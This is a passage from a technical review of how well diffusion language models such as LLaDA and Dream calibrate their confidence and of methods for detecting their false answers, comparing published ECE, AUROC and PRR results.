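| TriviaQA | 43.4% / 56.0% / 0.533 | 57.8% / 30.3% / 0.850 | 73.5% / 13.1% / 0.839 |

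The "paradox" is that LLaDA has the worst ECE on GSM8K but the best AUROC. Its AUROC is 0.215 higher than Qwen's (95% confidence interval 0.170 to 0.259), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Its lead over Llama is less than half as large, and Llama is ahead on SVAMP and level with it on GSM-Hard. LLaDA's AUROC is far higher than both models' only on MATH-500.

The difference in ECE on GSM8K is weaker evidence about diffusion than it seems, because most of it comes from LLaDA's lower accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Both models appear to be overconfident in this way, since their GSM8K figures stayed the same however Li and colleagues formed the bins. LLaDA's average confidence on GSM8K was therefore about 94%, and Qwen's about 92%. About 17 of the 19.5 points between their ECEs come from LLaDA's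 lower accuracy, and fewer than 3 from its higher confidence. On SVAMP, where LLaDA is as accurate as the other models, its ECE is close to Qwen's.

LLaDA's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than Qwen's do, but Qwen still has the lower error rate on GSM8K when each model answers only the questions it is most confident about. Averaged over every possible confidence cut-off, the error rate is 17.6% for LLaDA and 14.4% for Qwen, because Qwen makes far fewer mistakes overall.

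Li and colleagues also tested two versions of LLaDA2.0-mini on 200 GSM8K questions and found AUROCs of 0.798 and 0.824. The AUROCs agree with the result for LLaDA-8B, but the ECEs were 70.0% and 74.8%. An overconfident model can have an ECE that high only if it gets at most about 30% of the questions right. That is less than half of LLaDA-8B's accuracy, so the decoding settings may not have suited the newer models.

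### Harder problems and recalibration

LLaDA's average confidence hardly responds to difficulty. Li and colleagues sorted the GSM8K problems by the number of arithmetic operations in the reference solution.

| Operations | Accuracy | ECE | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 72.4% | 21.8% | 0.50 |
| 5 to 7 | 66.7% | 28.1% | 0.40 |
| 8 to 10 | 59.4% | 34.1% | 0.38 |
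| 11 or more | 52.0% | 41.7% | 0.34 |

On MATH-500, ECE rose from 63.4% at the easiest of five levels to 81.3% at the hardest. Accuracy and ECE add up to 94% or 95% in every row, so the model was about as confident on the hardest problems as on the easiest. Within each group, its confidence still gave some indication of which answers were right.

Temperature scaling partly corrects the miscalibration. Li and colleagues fitted a single temperature to 30% of the GSM8K questions and applied it to the other 70%. LLaDA's ECE fell from 31.0% to 12.1%, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 2.3%. Using five temperatures, one for each confidence band, lowered LLaDA's ECE to 10.1%. Neither version noticeably changed LLaDA's AUROC.

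Temperature scaling worked less well on the other tests. ECE fell from 73.7% to 42.5% on MATH-500, from 67.6% to 33.2% on GSM-Hard, and from 56.0% to 38.9% on TriviaQA. One reason is that temperature scaling can move a confidence of 90% towards 50% but never below it. LLaDA gets about 16% of MATH-500 right, so if all its confidences start above 50%, no temperature can bring its ECE on that test below about 34%.

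Other methods, such as isotonic regression and histogram binning, can map a confidence to any value. Li and colleagues tried these two and reported an ECE of zero on GSM8K. Such a perfect result suggests that they fitted and tested the methods on the same questions.

How well recalibration works also depends on which examples are used to fit the temperature. Fitting it to easy GSM8K problems reduced LLaDA's ECE on hard ones from 37.4% to 17.5%, and fitting it to hard problems reduced ECE on easy ones from 25.6% to 18.0%. But for Qwen, fitting it to hard problems raised ECE on easy ones from 5.5% to 12.2%.

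### Wrong sums and wrong facts

TriviaQA is the closest of these tests to measuring hallucination in the usual sense. LLaDA's AUROC on it was 0.533, which is close to chance. The model's average confidence was about 99%, though it got fewer than half the questions right.

Li and colleagues propose that LLaDA's confidence measures whether an answer is internally consistent. An arithmetic error usually contradicts the numbers around it, but "Yale is in Boston" is as consistent as "Yale is in New Haven". They tested this with 500 pairs of arithmetic statements and 500 pairs of trivia statements. The statements in each pair were identical except that one had the right answer and the other a wrong one. The table shows the average probability LLaDA gave to the right and wrong versions.

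| Substitution | LLaDA: right / wrong | LLaDA: AUROC | Qwen: right / wrong | Qwen: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a sum | 98.7% / 73.1% | 0.996 | 97.8% / 57.3% | 1.000 |
| Answer to a trivia question | 88.8% / 86.6% | 0.571 | 31.3% / 13.5% | 0.734 |

LLaDA's probability drops by 26 points for a wrong sum and by only 2 for a wrong fact, which fits its good results on arithmetic and poor ones on trivia. But Qwen's drops by more in both cases, so the experiment doesn't explain why LLaDA ranks its GSM8K answers better than Qwen does. A possible explanation is that LLaDA's final pass covers the whole solution, so a later step can expose an error in an earlier one, whereas Qwen's probabilities for the early steps are fixed before the later ones exist. The experiment can't test this because its sums are only one line long.

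Answer length doesn't explain the advantage either. When Li and colleagues split the GSM8K answers into three groups by length, LLaDA's AUROC was between 0.762 and 0.852, and Qwen's was between 0.585 and 0.665.

Confidence isn't always useful on structured problems. On three tasks from a set of hard reasoning problems, LLaDA's confidence averaged 97% to 99% and had almost no relation to whether its answers were right. LLaDA scored 0% on one of these tasks, which was to evaluate true-or-false expressions. Guessing would get about half right, so the score probably reflects the format of the answers rather than the reasoning.

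### Questions with typing errors

Real users make typing errors, and a model that reads the whole question at once might be expected to cope with them better. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, tested LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on 400 GSM8K questions, first clean and then with characters swapped. They recorded the commitment confidence κ of each answer token and combined the n values with a geometric mean:

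c = (κ₁ · κ₂ · … · κₙ)^(1/n)

Typing errors in the questions cut LLaDA's accuracy from 0.560 to 0.373, while its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.428 to 0.610. On the questions with typing errors, its average confidence was 0.0022 higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The table compares AUROC for all four models.

| Model | Type | Clean | With typing errors | 95% interval with errors |
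|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | autoregressive | 0.741 | 0.628 | 0.570 to 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | autoregressive | 0.624 | 0.612 | 0.554 to 0.668 |
| LLaDA-8B | diffusion | 0.666 | 0.575 | 0.518 to 0.632 |
| Dream-7B | diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 | 0.483 to 0.596 |

Yadav and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that diffusion models lose more of their ranking ability when questions contain typing errors. LLaMA-3 lost 0.113, more than LLaDA's 0.091, and Dream lost only 0.025. On average, the autoregressive models were ahead by 0.068 on clean questions and 0.063 on damaged ones, so the errors didn't widen the gap. The two diffusion models did end up lowest, but only the difference between LLaMA-3 and Dream is statistically clear.

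LLaDA's confidence stays near its maximum, but this isn't true of all diffusion models. When questions contained typing errors, 99.2% of LLaDA's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.95, compared with 18.0% for Dream, another diffusion model, and 2.2% for the autoregressive LLaMA-3. Dream's share was 77.8% on clean questions, so its confidence fell when the questions were harder to read.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that LLaDA silently repairs a garbled question into one that makes sense, then solves the repaired question with full confidence. To test this, they asked LLaDA and LLaMA-3 to rewrite each question they had confidently got wrong, then solve the new version. Each model reached the right answer about 23% of the time and repeated its original mistake about 27% of the time. The two models therefore handle garbled questions similarly and differ mainly in how confident they are afterwards.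 But silent repair can explain only some of the errors, because the models recovered so few correct answers.

Swapping characters can also change a number, such as 12 to 21, which makes the official answer wrong for the question the model received. These changes don't explain LLaDA's low AUROC, which was even lower, at 0.550, on the 46% of damaged questions whose numbers were unchanged.

Real spelling mistakes seem to do less harm. When Yadav and colleagues replaced words with common human misspellings and left the numbers unchanged, LLaDA's AUROC was 0.633. Its accuracy was 76.5%, higher than the 56.0% on clean questions in the main test. Misspellings can't have improved the model, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

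### What rescaling can't restore

Temperature scaling cut LLaDA's ECE on the damaged questions from 0.610 to 0.133 but left AUROC at 0.575. It doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so a wrong answer ranked above a right one stays above it. The same is true of any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence.

The improvement in ECE is almost meaningless. The fitted temperature hit the upper limit of the range that Yadav and colleagues searched, which pushed every confidence close to 50% regardless of the question. With accuracy at 37%, that alone gives an ECE of about 13%.

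A simple classifier that reads the network's hidden states (its internal activations) can tell clean questions from damaged ones almost perfectly. But when Yadav and colleagues used such a detector to predict which answers were right, its AUROC was 0.533. The detector fails because typing errors barely predict whether the model will get a particular question wrong. Yadav and colleagues argue instead that a score for the question can't help because it is the same for every possible answer to that question. That explanation isn't quite right, since AUROC here compares answers to different questions, and a score for how hard each question is would help. A classifier trained to predict correctness from the question's hidden states alone reached 0.647.

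The answer's hidden states provide better information. Yadav and colleagues averaged them over the answer's tokens and fitted a logistic regression to 200 labelled examples, without changing the model's weights. Sampling more answers and checking how often they agreed worked even better.

| Method, on questions with typing errors | Extra answers generated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment confidence | 0 | 0.575 |
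| Hidden-state readout | 0 | 0.665 |
| Agreement with other answers | 1 | 0.711 |
| Agreement and readout combined | 1 | 0.754 |
| Agreement with other answers | 2 | 0.771 |
| Agreement with other answers | 10 | 0.842 |

The readout takes little compute but is unreliable. If a system answers only the half of the questions it ranks highest, the readout reduces the error rate on those from 57.5% to 49.5%, which is still very high. On GSM8K, it improved the ranking for three of four random sets of typing errors and worsened it for the fourth. It helped on only 5 of 11 benchmarks, and it lowered AUROC by 0.070 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. It also has to be refitted for each new task. The readout raised the AUROC of LLaMA-3, an autoregressive model, from 0.628 to 0.721, so its benefit is not specific to diffusion models.

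Filling in tokens in order of confidence tends to make a model's answers similar whether or not they are right, so the success of repeated sampling is reassuring. On these questions, LLaDA's answers evidently still varied enough for agreement among them to be informative. Each extra answer requires a complete run of the sampler.

### Why the studies disagree about LLaDA

On clean GSM8K questions, LLaDA's AUROC is 0.826 in one study and 0.666 in the other. A third study, *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026), reports only calibration for LLaDA. All three use the same instruction-tuned model.

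| Study | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | final-pass, arithmetic mean | 62.9% | 31.2% | 0.826 |
| Yadav and colleagues | commitment, geometric mean | 56.0% | 42.8% | 0.666 |
| Jiang and Park | commitment, geometric mean | 76.1% | 17.5% | not reported |

The ECEs differ mostly because the accuracies do. Accuracy and ECE add up to between 93% and 99% in each row, so LLaDA's average confidence was high in all three studies, but its accuracy varied with their settings. LLaDA's ECE on GSM8K therefore depends on the settings as well as the model.

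The kind of average doesn't explain the difference in AUROC. On a subset of GSM8K, Li and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.855 for LLaDA with the arithmetic mean and 0.84 with the geometric mean. The two are close because most tokens in a long answer are easy. In an answer with 199 tokens at 0.99 and one decisive token at 0.30, the arithmetic mean is 0.987 and the geometric mean is 0.984. Both would be 0.990 without the doubtful token, which shows why either average stays so high when the answer is wrong.

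For autoregressive models, commitment confidence and final-pass confidence are the same, and the two studies nearly agree. Qwen2.5-7B has an AUROC of 0.611 in one and 0.624 in the other, and the two Llama versions have 0.737 and 0.741. Only LLaDA's result differs much between the studies, which suggests that the choice of pass contributes to the gap. Li and colleagues also found that the choice matters within their own data, where AUROC was 0.724 when they averaged the probabilities of the tokens filled so far over all the denoising steps, but 0.547 at the last recorded step. Neither measure is quite the same as commitment confidence, and the studies also differ in length limits and sample size, so the choice of pass may not account for the whole gap.

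The reason the final pass behaves so differently is less clear, but it may be that masked training penalises errors only at masked positions. Every token is visible in the final pass, so training hasn't taught the model what probabilities to assign there. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* about a model's ability to find errors in finished text. When they planted one wrong token in a computer program, LLaDA was least confident about that token only 17.8% of the time, and Dream only 9.4%.

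Final-pass confidence plausibly reflects two effects, though none of these studies tests this directly. The model can see the token it is scoring and mostly copies it, which would keep confidence high. Confidence would then drop when the token clashes strongly with its surroundings, as a wrong sum does. This would explain why Li and colleagues found high confidence throughout, with good ranking on arithmetic and poor ranking on facts. There is some evidence for the copying. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaDA kept its own wrong tokens 70.1% of the time when it reread them. In the substitution test, LLaDA also gave a high probability to both the right and the wrong trivia answer, while Qwen gave a low probability to both.

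Commitment confidence comes from masked positions, which the model is trained to predict. On passages from news and scientific articles, Yu and colleagues found that LLaDA's ECE for masked tokens was below about 3%. But predicting a hidden word in human-written text is easier than judging an answer. When LLaDA writes, it relies on its own earlier words, which may be wrong, and a token can be the natural next step in a mistaken argument. A model can therefore be well calibrated on single words and still be 99% confident but only 56% accurate on whole answers.

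Two reported AUROCs for LLaDA's confidence on TriviaQA aren't comparable. Yadav and colleagues list 0.685 and Li and colleagues found 0.533, but the higher figure uses commitment confidence on the 200 questions set aside for fitting the readout, apparently with typing errors. The GSM8K figure in the same list, 0.619, also differs from Yadav and colleagues' main result of 0.575 on the test questions.

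Still, the higher figure suggests that commitment confidence may work better than final-pass confidence on facts. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, where they tested LLaDA 1.5 on TriviaQA. They scored each measure by how much rejecting the least confident answers raised the average quality of the rest, where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is ideal. Commitment confidence scored 0.43, and a perplexity measure designed for autoregressive models scored 0.04. But commitment confidence also scored higher on GSM8K, by 0.30 to 0.04, so the results don't show that each kind of confidence suits a different subject.

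### Averaging over altered copies of the model

Jiang and Park try to improve calibration while the model generates text. A single network may give a token a 95% probability even if a tiny change to its weights would have made it 55%. Their method, BAYESER, looks for tokens that stay likely when the weights change slightly.

Before generation, the method uses training examples to estimate which changes to the model's weights would affect its predictions least. From these estimates it builds a probability distribution over weights, centred on the original model, that allows larger changes where they affect predictions less. It then draws ten altered copies of the model from this distribution. The copies differ only in the last one to four layers, and the original model needs no further training. At each denoising step, the sampler does the following:

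1. Run the altered copies on the partly filled text and average their probabilities for each blank. If p_s(v) is the probability that copy s gives to token v, the average is p̄(v) = (1/10) · Σ p_s(v).
2. Compute the entropy of each averaged distribution, H = −Σ p̄(v) log p̄(v).
3. Count the blanks whose top averaged probability is above a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90.
4. Fill that many blanks, or one if there are none, starting with the lowest entropy.

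If five copies give "Ulm" a probability of 0.95 and five give it 0.55, the average is 0.75 and the blank will probably be filled later. A blank where all ten copies give 0.92 is filled first.

The table gives accuracy and ECE. "Threshold" fills every blank where the model's confidence is above 0.9, and "entropy order" ranks blanks by the entropy of the original model alone. For Dream, the BAYESER column uses the settings with the best calibration. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a programming test, and in Countdown the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number.

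| Test | Dream: threshold | Dream: entropy order | Dream: BAYESER | LLaDA: threshold | LLaDA: BAYESER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 57.6% / 29.2% | 57.0% / 29.0% | 56.7% / 16.3% | 39.4% / 47.6% | 41.3% / 43.6% |
| HumanEval | 54.9% / 30.9% | 57.3% / 27.3% | 55.1% / 20.2% | 18.3% / 69.1% | 23.2% / 62.8% |
| GSM8K | 76.2% / 10.0% | 78.2% / 7.1% | 76.9% / 6.5% | 76.1% / 17.5% | 75.9% / 16.7% |
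| MATH-500 | 42.4% / 45.5% | 40.0% / 46.3% | 43.5% / 42.7% | 38.0% / 53.7% | 35.4% / 54.6% |
| Sudoku | 97.6% / 3.1% | 97.6% / 3.0% | 97.4% / 3.0% | 85.6% / 9.6% | 85.5% / 9.8% |
| Countdown | 18.9% / 66.5% | 23.9% / 60.1% | 27.8% / 25.7% | 35.1% / 53.7% | 28.8% / 54.1% |

For Dream, the method clearly reduces ECE on code and on Countdown with little or no loss of accuracy. The HumanEval result used the distribution fitted to MBPP, so a fitted distribution can carry over to a similar task. On GSM8K, most of the gain comes from ordering blanks by entropy, which doesn't require altered copies. For LLaDA, the gains are small on code and absent on MATH-500, Sudoku and Countdown, and accuracy on Countdown falls by six points.

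Jiang and Park don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the method helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Averaging several distributions tends to lower their peaks, which alone would reduce an overconfident model's ECE. They also didn't include temperature scaling, the natural comparison.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between an answer's confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so lower is better. On MBPP, BAYESER improved Dream's score from 0.319 to 0.256, which is still slightly worse than the 0.25 from giving every program a confidence of 50%. On GSM8K, the score of 0.170 is slightly better than the 0.178 from always stating the model's average accuracy.

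The extra passes increased Dream's running time on HumanEval from 13.4 minutes with the ordinary threshold to 17.4 to 22.1 minutes with one altered layer and 28.8 to 52.9 minutes with four. Memory use rose by less than a tenth. The size of the changes also needs careful tuning, because Dream solved none of 128 MBPP problems with the loosest setting across four layers.

### Asking the model directly

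Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of the two answers. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, did this with LLaDA and Dream. The prompts, such as "Does this document express" followed by a label, had a single masked position for the answer. The raw scores weren't calibrated, and Kumar used 200 labelled examples to choose a temperature and the thresholds for a "yes".

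The layout of the prompt strongly affected the answers. When one prompt listed all the labels with a masked answer for each, the first answer was "yes" 99.4% of the time on a collection of texts labelled by emotion and 100% of the time on a collection of news stories. Asking about each label separately removed this effect. A model can therefore give a very confident answer that depends more on the position of the blank than on the question.

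Users more often ask a chatbot how sure it is and get a percentage in reply. No published study seems to measure how well these percentages match accuracy for diffusion models, but research on language models in general gives some idea of what to expect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stated confidence in their preferred answers averaged 88%, and their overconfidence grew as tasks became harder. On some easy questions they were underconfident, with stated confidence of 80.5% and accuracy of 92.0%.

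A test of a diffusion model's stated confidence would have to control for the order in which the sampler fixes tokens. If the percentage has a reserved position, the sampler could fix it early, like the multiple-choice letters that Yeom and colleagues studied. The model would then have stated its confidence before it had an answer.

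## Can the denoising record show that an answer is false?

On every pass, a diffusion model produces probabilities and a best guess for every blank, and some of those guesses may never reach the finished text. The sampler computes this denoising record anyway, so keeping it takes little extra work. If false answers have different records from true ones, a detector could flag them without generating the answer again.

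The denoising records of true and false answers differ on average. The model's uncertainty about each token when the sampler fixed it is one of the simplest and most useful parts of the record. More elaborate detectors add less than their developers' comparisons suggest. When the model is confident in a false answer throughout denoising, the record looks much like that of a true answer.

### Which of the older detectors still work?

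Researchers have built three main kinds of detector for autoregressive models.

- **Token probabilities.** Perplexity and similar scores treat an answer as doubtful if the model gave its tokens low probabilities.
- **Agreement among repeated answers.** The model answers the same question several times, and disagreement counts as doubt. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "the Black Sea" and "it ends in the Black Sea" count as one, adds up the probabilities in each group, and takes the entropy over the groups. Kernel Language Entropy (KLE) uses only the texts, comparing the meaning of every pair.
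- **Classifiers on hidden states.** A small network learns from labelled examples to predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations. One called SAPLMA reads the activations at the last token of the answer.

Vazhentsev and colleagues ran all three kinds on four diffusion models: LLaDA 1.5, Dream-7B, DiffusionGemma, and ReFusion, another masked model with 8 billion parameters. The eight datasets covered summaries (XSum and SamSum), translation (two sets), questions about a passage (CoQA), trivia (TriviaQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU) and arithmetic (GSM8K).

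They scored detectors by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The detector rejects the most doubtful answers first, up to half of them, and the average quality of the remaining answers forms a curve. If A is the area under that curve,

PRR = (A_detector − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

The ratio is 0 for a detector that rejects answers at random, 1 for one that rejects the worst answers first, and below 0 for one that tends to reject good answers. Suppose five of ten answers are wrong and a detector rejects five. If the rejected answers are, in order, wrong, wrong, right, wrong and wrong, the ratio is 0.59. If they alternate between wrong and right, starting with a wrong one, it is 0.18. Unlike AUROC, the ratio also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with translations.

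The table gives the mean over the eight datasets.

| Detector | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| KLE | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| SAPLMA | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Commitment confidence | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Perplexity transfers worst. It uses the probabilities from the last denoising step, when the model's input already contains nearly all the tokens being scored. That may be why perplexity scored only 0.04 on TriviaQA with LLaDA 1.5, compared with 0.43 for commitment confidence.

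Semantic entropy has the same problem because it weights each answer by its probability. KLE ignores probabilities and does much better on the three masked models. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty probabilities with an estimate based on the ELBO, obtained by masking random parts of the finished answer and measuring how well the model restores them. With this estimate, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.19 to 0.27 on LLaDA 1.5 and from 0.12 to 0.28 on ReFusion, but fell from 0.26 to 0.15 on Dream, although they describe the improvement as consistent.

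SAPLMA also works on diffusion language models, with two reservations. It was trained on 500 to 1,000 labelled answers to questions from the same dataset as the test questions, and such classifiers usually get much worse on data unlike their training data. It can also fail on familiar data, scoring between 0.00 and 0.04 on CoQA for all four models.

Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't run the same tests on an autoregressive model, so their results show which detectors work on diffusion models but not how much worse each one performs there than on autoregressive models.

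### Signals in the record

Besides commitment confidence, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested several signals that need no training and no extra answers. Four of them are:

- **Changes of best guess.** If the leading guess for a position goes from "Baltic" to "Black", back to "Baltic" and then to "Black" again, that is three changes. The score is the average number per token.
- **Number of passes.** A sampler with a confidence threshold fills fewer blanks at a time when the model is unsure, so a doubtful answer takes more passes. This signal disappears if the sampler always fills one token per pass.
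- **Difference from the final text.** On each pass, the detector takes the model's best guess for every position and uses a separate language model to measure how far the resulting text differs in meaning from the finished answer. It then averages over the passes.
- **Average entropy.** This is the mean entropy of the model's predictions over all positions and passes.

| Signal, mean PRR | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
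|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of best guess | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Number of passes | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Difference from final text | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Average entropy | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Commitment confidence | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The number of times the model changes its guess is the weakest signal on average, perhaps because it counts a switch from "flows" to "empties" the same as a switch from one sea to another. Commitment confidence is the best signal on LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, but average entropy is slightly better on ReFusion and clearly better on DiffusionGemma. DiffusionGemma can replace a token after accepting it, so perhaps no single moment captures its confidence.

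Answers to MMLU questions leave almost no denoising record, because the models only have to give a letter and usually do so in a single pass. On this test, the first three signals scored close to zero for LLaDA 1.5. On XSum, a summarisation test, none of these signals scored above 0.18 for any model. XSum is one of the few tests here that bear on faithfulness to a source, so the better results on trivia may not carry over to a system that summarises documents.

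### Multiplying two signals

D-CoCoA, the method that Vazhentsev and colleagues propose, combines confidence with stability. Its local version multiplies two numbers:

doubt = [ −(1/n) · Σ log κᵢ ] × [ average difference from the final text ]

Here κᵢ is the commitment confidence of token i, and n is the number of tokens. The local version measures the difference within each block. A global version uses the ELBO-based estimate instead of commitment confidence, compares whole texts, and also multiplies by the number of passes. DiffusionGemma has no mask symbol, so its global version keeps commitment confidence.

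If an answer's tokens have a typical confidence of 0.90, the first factor is 0.105, and multiplying it by an average difference of 0.6 gives a doubt of 0.063. If the typical confidence is 0.50, the first factor is 0.693, and an average difference of 0.1 gives a doubt of 0.069. The method therefore assigns nearly the same doubt to a high-confidence answer whose text changed a lot as to a low-confidence answer whose text hardly changed. Because the two factors are multiplied, an answer whose text never changed gets a doubt close to zero, however low its confidence was.

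The local version has a mean PRR of 0.35 on LLaDA 1.5, 0.46 on Dream, 0.31 on ReFusion and 0.29 on DiffusionGemma. Its gain over commitment confidence alone is large only on Dream. On LLaDA 1.5, the second factor raised the score on TriviaQA from 0.43 to 0.53 but lowered it on GSM8K from 0.30 to 0.23.

The stronger argument for the method is that it adds only about one hundredth of the running time that the best sampling methods add. On TriviaQA, it needed 0.2 trillion extra arithmetic operations per answer, compared with 95 trillion for KLE, because it never runs the diffusion model again. With a little more computation, users can generate one extra answer and include its agreement with the first, which raised the mean on LLaDA 1.5 from 0.35 to 0.37. A second extra answer raised it to 0.38, level with the best sampling method tested on that model.

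None of these scores reliably detects false answers. On DiffusionGemma, the average AUROC is 0.631 for the global version of D-CoCoA and 0.635 for commitment confidence.

Vazhentsev and colleagues support the use of text differences with a theorem. It states that the average difference from the final text can't exceed the model's training loss:

E[average difference] ≤ loss

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right and that the comparison of texts is perfect, giving 0 when two texts mean the same thing and 1 otherwise. If the probabilities are wrong, the bound becomes loss + ε, where ε is the average gap between the model's probability for its best guess and the true probability.

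The theorem gives the method little support. LLaDA's probabilities for whole answers are far from exact, so ε could be large. The result also concerns averages over real text with random masks, as Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a detector must judge individual answers the model wrote. The inequality is often uninformative, because the average difference can never exceed 1 while the loss is summed over tokens. A 20-token answer with a loss of 0.1 per token already has a total loss of 2. Most importantly, the theorem links instability to text that is hard to predict, but a false statement can be easy to predict.

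### Detectors that learn from the record

Other researchers train a classifier to find the telltale parts of the record. Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TraceDet*, were among the first to do this for diffusion models. Their detector takes the entropy at every position on every step. One network gives each step i a probability pᵢ of being worth keeping, and a second network sees only the steps that were kept and predicts whether the answer is false. Nobody labels the steps, so the two networks learn together from the final verdicts, with the loss

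loss = classification error + β · Σ [ pᵢ log(pᵢ/τ) + (1 − pᵢ) log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − τ)) ]

The second term penalises the detector for keeping much more or less than a share τ of the steps, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The detector worked best when it kept 20% to 30%.

The tests used LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B with TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions). The method's average AUROC was 0.720 for LLaDA and 0.808 for Dream. Averaging the entropy gave 0.628 and 0.653, and a classifier given every step gave 0.691 and 0.784. Most of the gain over averaging therefore comes from training a classifier, and choosing which steps to give it adds only 0.02 to 0.03.

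Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynHD* that much of the denoising record is padding. Diffusion models fill a fixed number of positions, so when an answer is short, most of them hold end-of-text symbols.

1. Discard the padding, then summarise each step by the average entropy of the remaining tokens, the highest entropy, and the average of the few highest.
2. Predict from the question alone how these three numbers would develop during a correct answer. The network that does this learns only from correct answers.
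3. Compare the actual development with the predicted one, and classify the answer from the difference.

In the paper's examples, entropy falls smoothly towards zero during correct answers but levels off or rises again near the end of false ones. The average AUROC was 0.842 for LLaDA and 0.843 for Dream. Keeping the padding lowered the score by around 10 points, so removing it is one of the most valuable steps in the method.

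DynHD's 12-point lead over TraceDet on LLaDA is less certain than it looks. The table in *DynHD* repeats, to the decimal, the scores Chang and colleagues published for TraceDet and its rivals, but the two groups used different setups. Chang and colleagues used 200 test questions per dataset, with Qwen3-8B judging the open-ended answers, while Qian and colleagues used 300 test questions, 1,400 training questions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With only 200 questions, an AUROC of 0.74 is also uncertain by about seven points either way.

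Vazhentsev and colleagues trained both detectors on the same data, and the lead disappeared.

| Detector, mean PRR | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| DynHD | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Commitment confidence, untrained | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On average, neither trained detector clearly beats commitment confidence, which the sampler has already computed, though the detectors are more useful on some kinds of question. On TriviaQA, TraceDet only matched commitment confidence on LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, but it led by 0.64 to 0.45 on ReFusion and by 0.54 to 0.44 on DiffusionGemma. On SamSum, which involves summarizing conversations, both detectors scored below zero on DiffusionGemma even though they had been trained on labelled examples of the same task.

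Trained detectors also lose accuracy when the questions differ from those they were trained on. Qian and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, for all six combinations. DynHD's AUROC averaged 0.729 and TraceDet's 0.663. DynHD's AUROC barely fell when it was trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA (0.854), but it dropped to 0.654 when it was trained on HotpotQA and tested on CommonsenseQA. As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, a detector needs correct answers from the same field to learn how a correct answer normally develops, and these are hardest to collect where users most need a detector. A later detector, *DeMTS* (2026), treats the record as a set of interacting time series, but it also has to learn from examples.

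### A detector without training

Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, avoid the transfer problem by using a fixed formula:

TRE = Σ (t/T) · Σ Hₜ(i), summing over steps t = 1 to T and over the positions i fixed at step t

Hₜ(i) is the entropy at position i on step t. In a run of four steps, a token with an entropy of 1 adds 0.25 to the score if the sampler fixes it on the first step and 1 if on the last. The average AUROC was 0.827 for LLaDA and 0.811 for Dream on the same three datasets that Chang and colleagues used. Both averages are well above either trained detector's scores on unfamiliar questions, though Weng and colleagues' table also repeats TraceDet's published scores.

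Weng and colleagues give the late steps more weight, but this makes little difference. With equal weights, AUROC for LLaDA fell from 0.822 to 0.811 on TriviaQA and stayed at 0.790 on CommonsenseQA. The choice of which tokens to count matters far more. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.639 using the entropy of tokens that were still masked and 0.539 using the entropy of tokens already in place. TRE is therefore similar to commitment confidence, but it uses the entropy of the whole distribution instead of the probability of the chosen token.

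The formula might look better than it is for two reasons. It adds up entropies without dividing by the number of tokens, so it would also pick up any tendency for wrong answers to be longer. It might also be detecting broken text, since the false names that Weng and colleagues use as illustrations include the garbled "Kykonos" and "ThesmPs". That is less useful than detecting a plausible wrong name, because readers can often see for themselves that text is broken.

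### Choosing between runs

Detectors compare answers to different questions. The record can also help choose among several attempts at the same question. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decoding Paths in Masked Diffusion Models by Quantifying Uncertainty*, define two quantities for this, which they call Denoising Entropy. State entropy, h, is the average entropy of the blanks that remain at one step. Path entropy is the average of h over the whole run:

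path entropy = (1/N) · Σ h(zₜ), summing over the N steps, where zₜ is the partly filled text at step t

One of Chen and colleagues' methods generates several complete answers and keeps the one with the lowest path entropy. The other runs several attempts in parallel and, at regular intervals, drops those with high state entropy and copies those with low state entropy. They report that both methods raise accuracy on reasoning, planning and programming tests.

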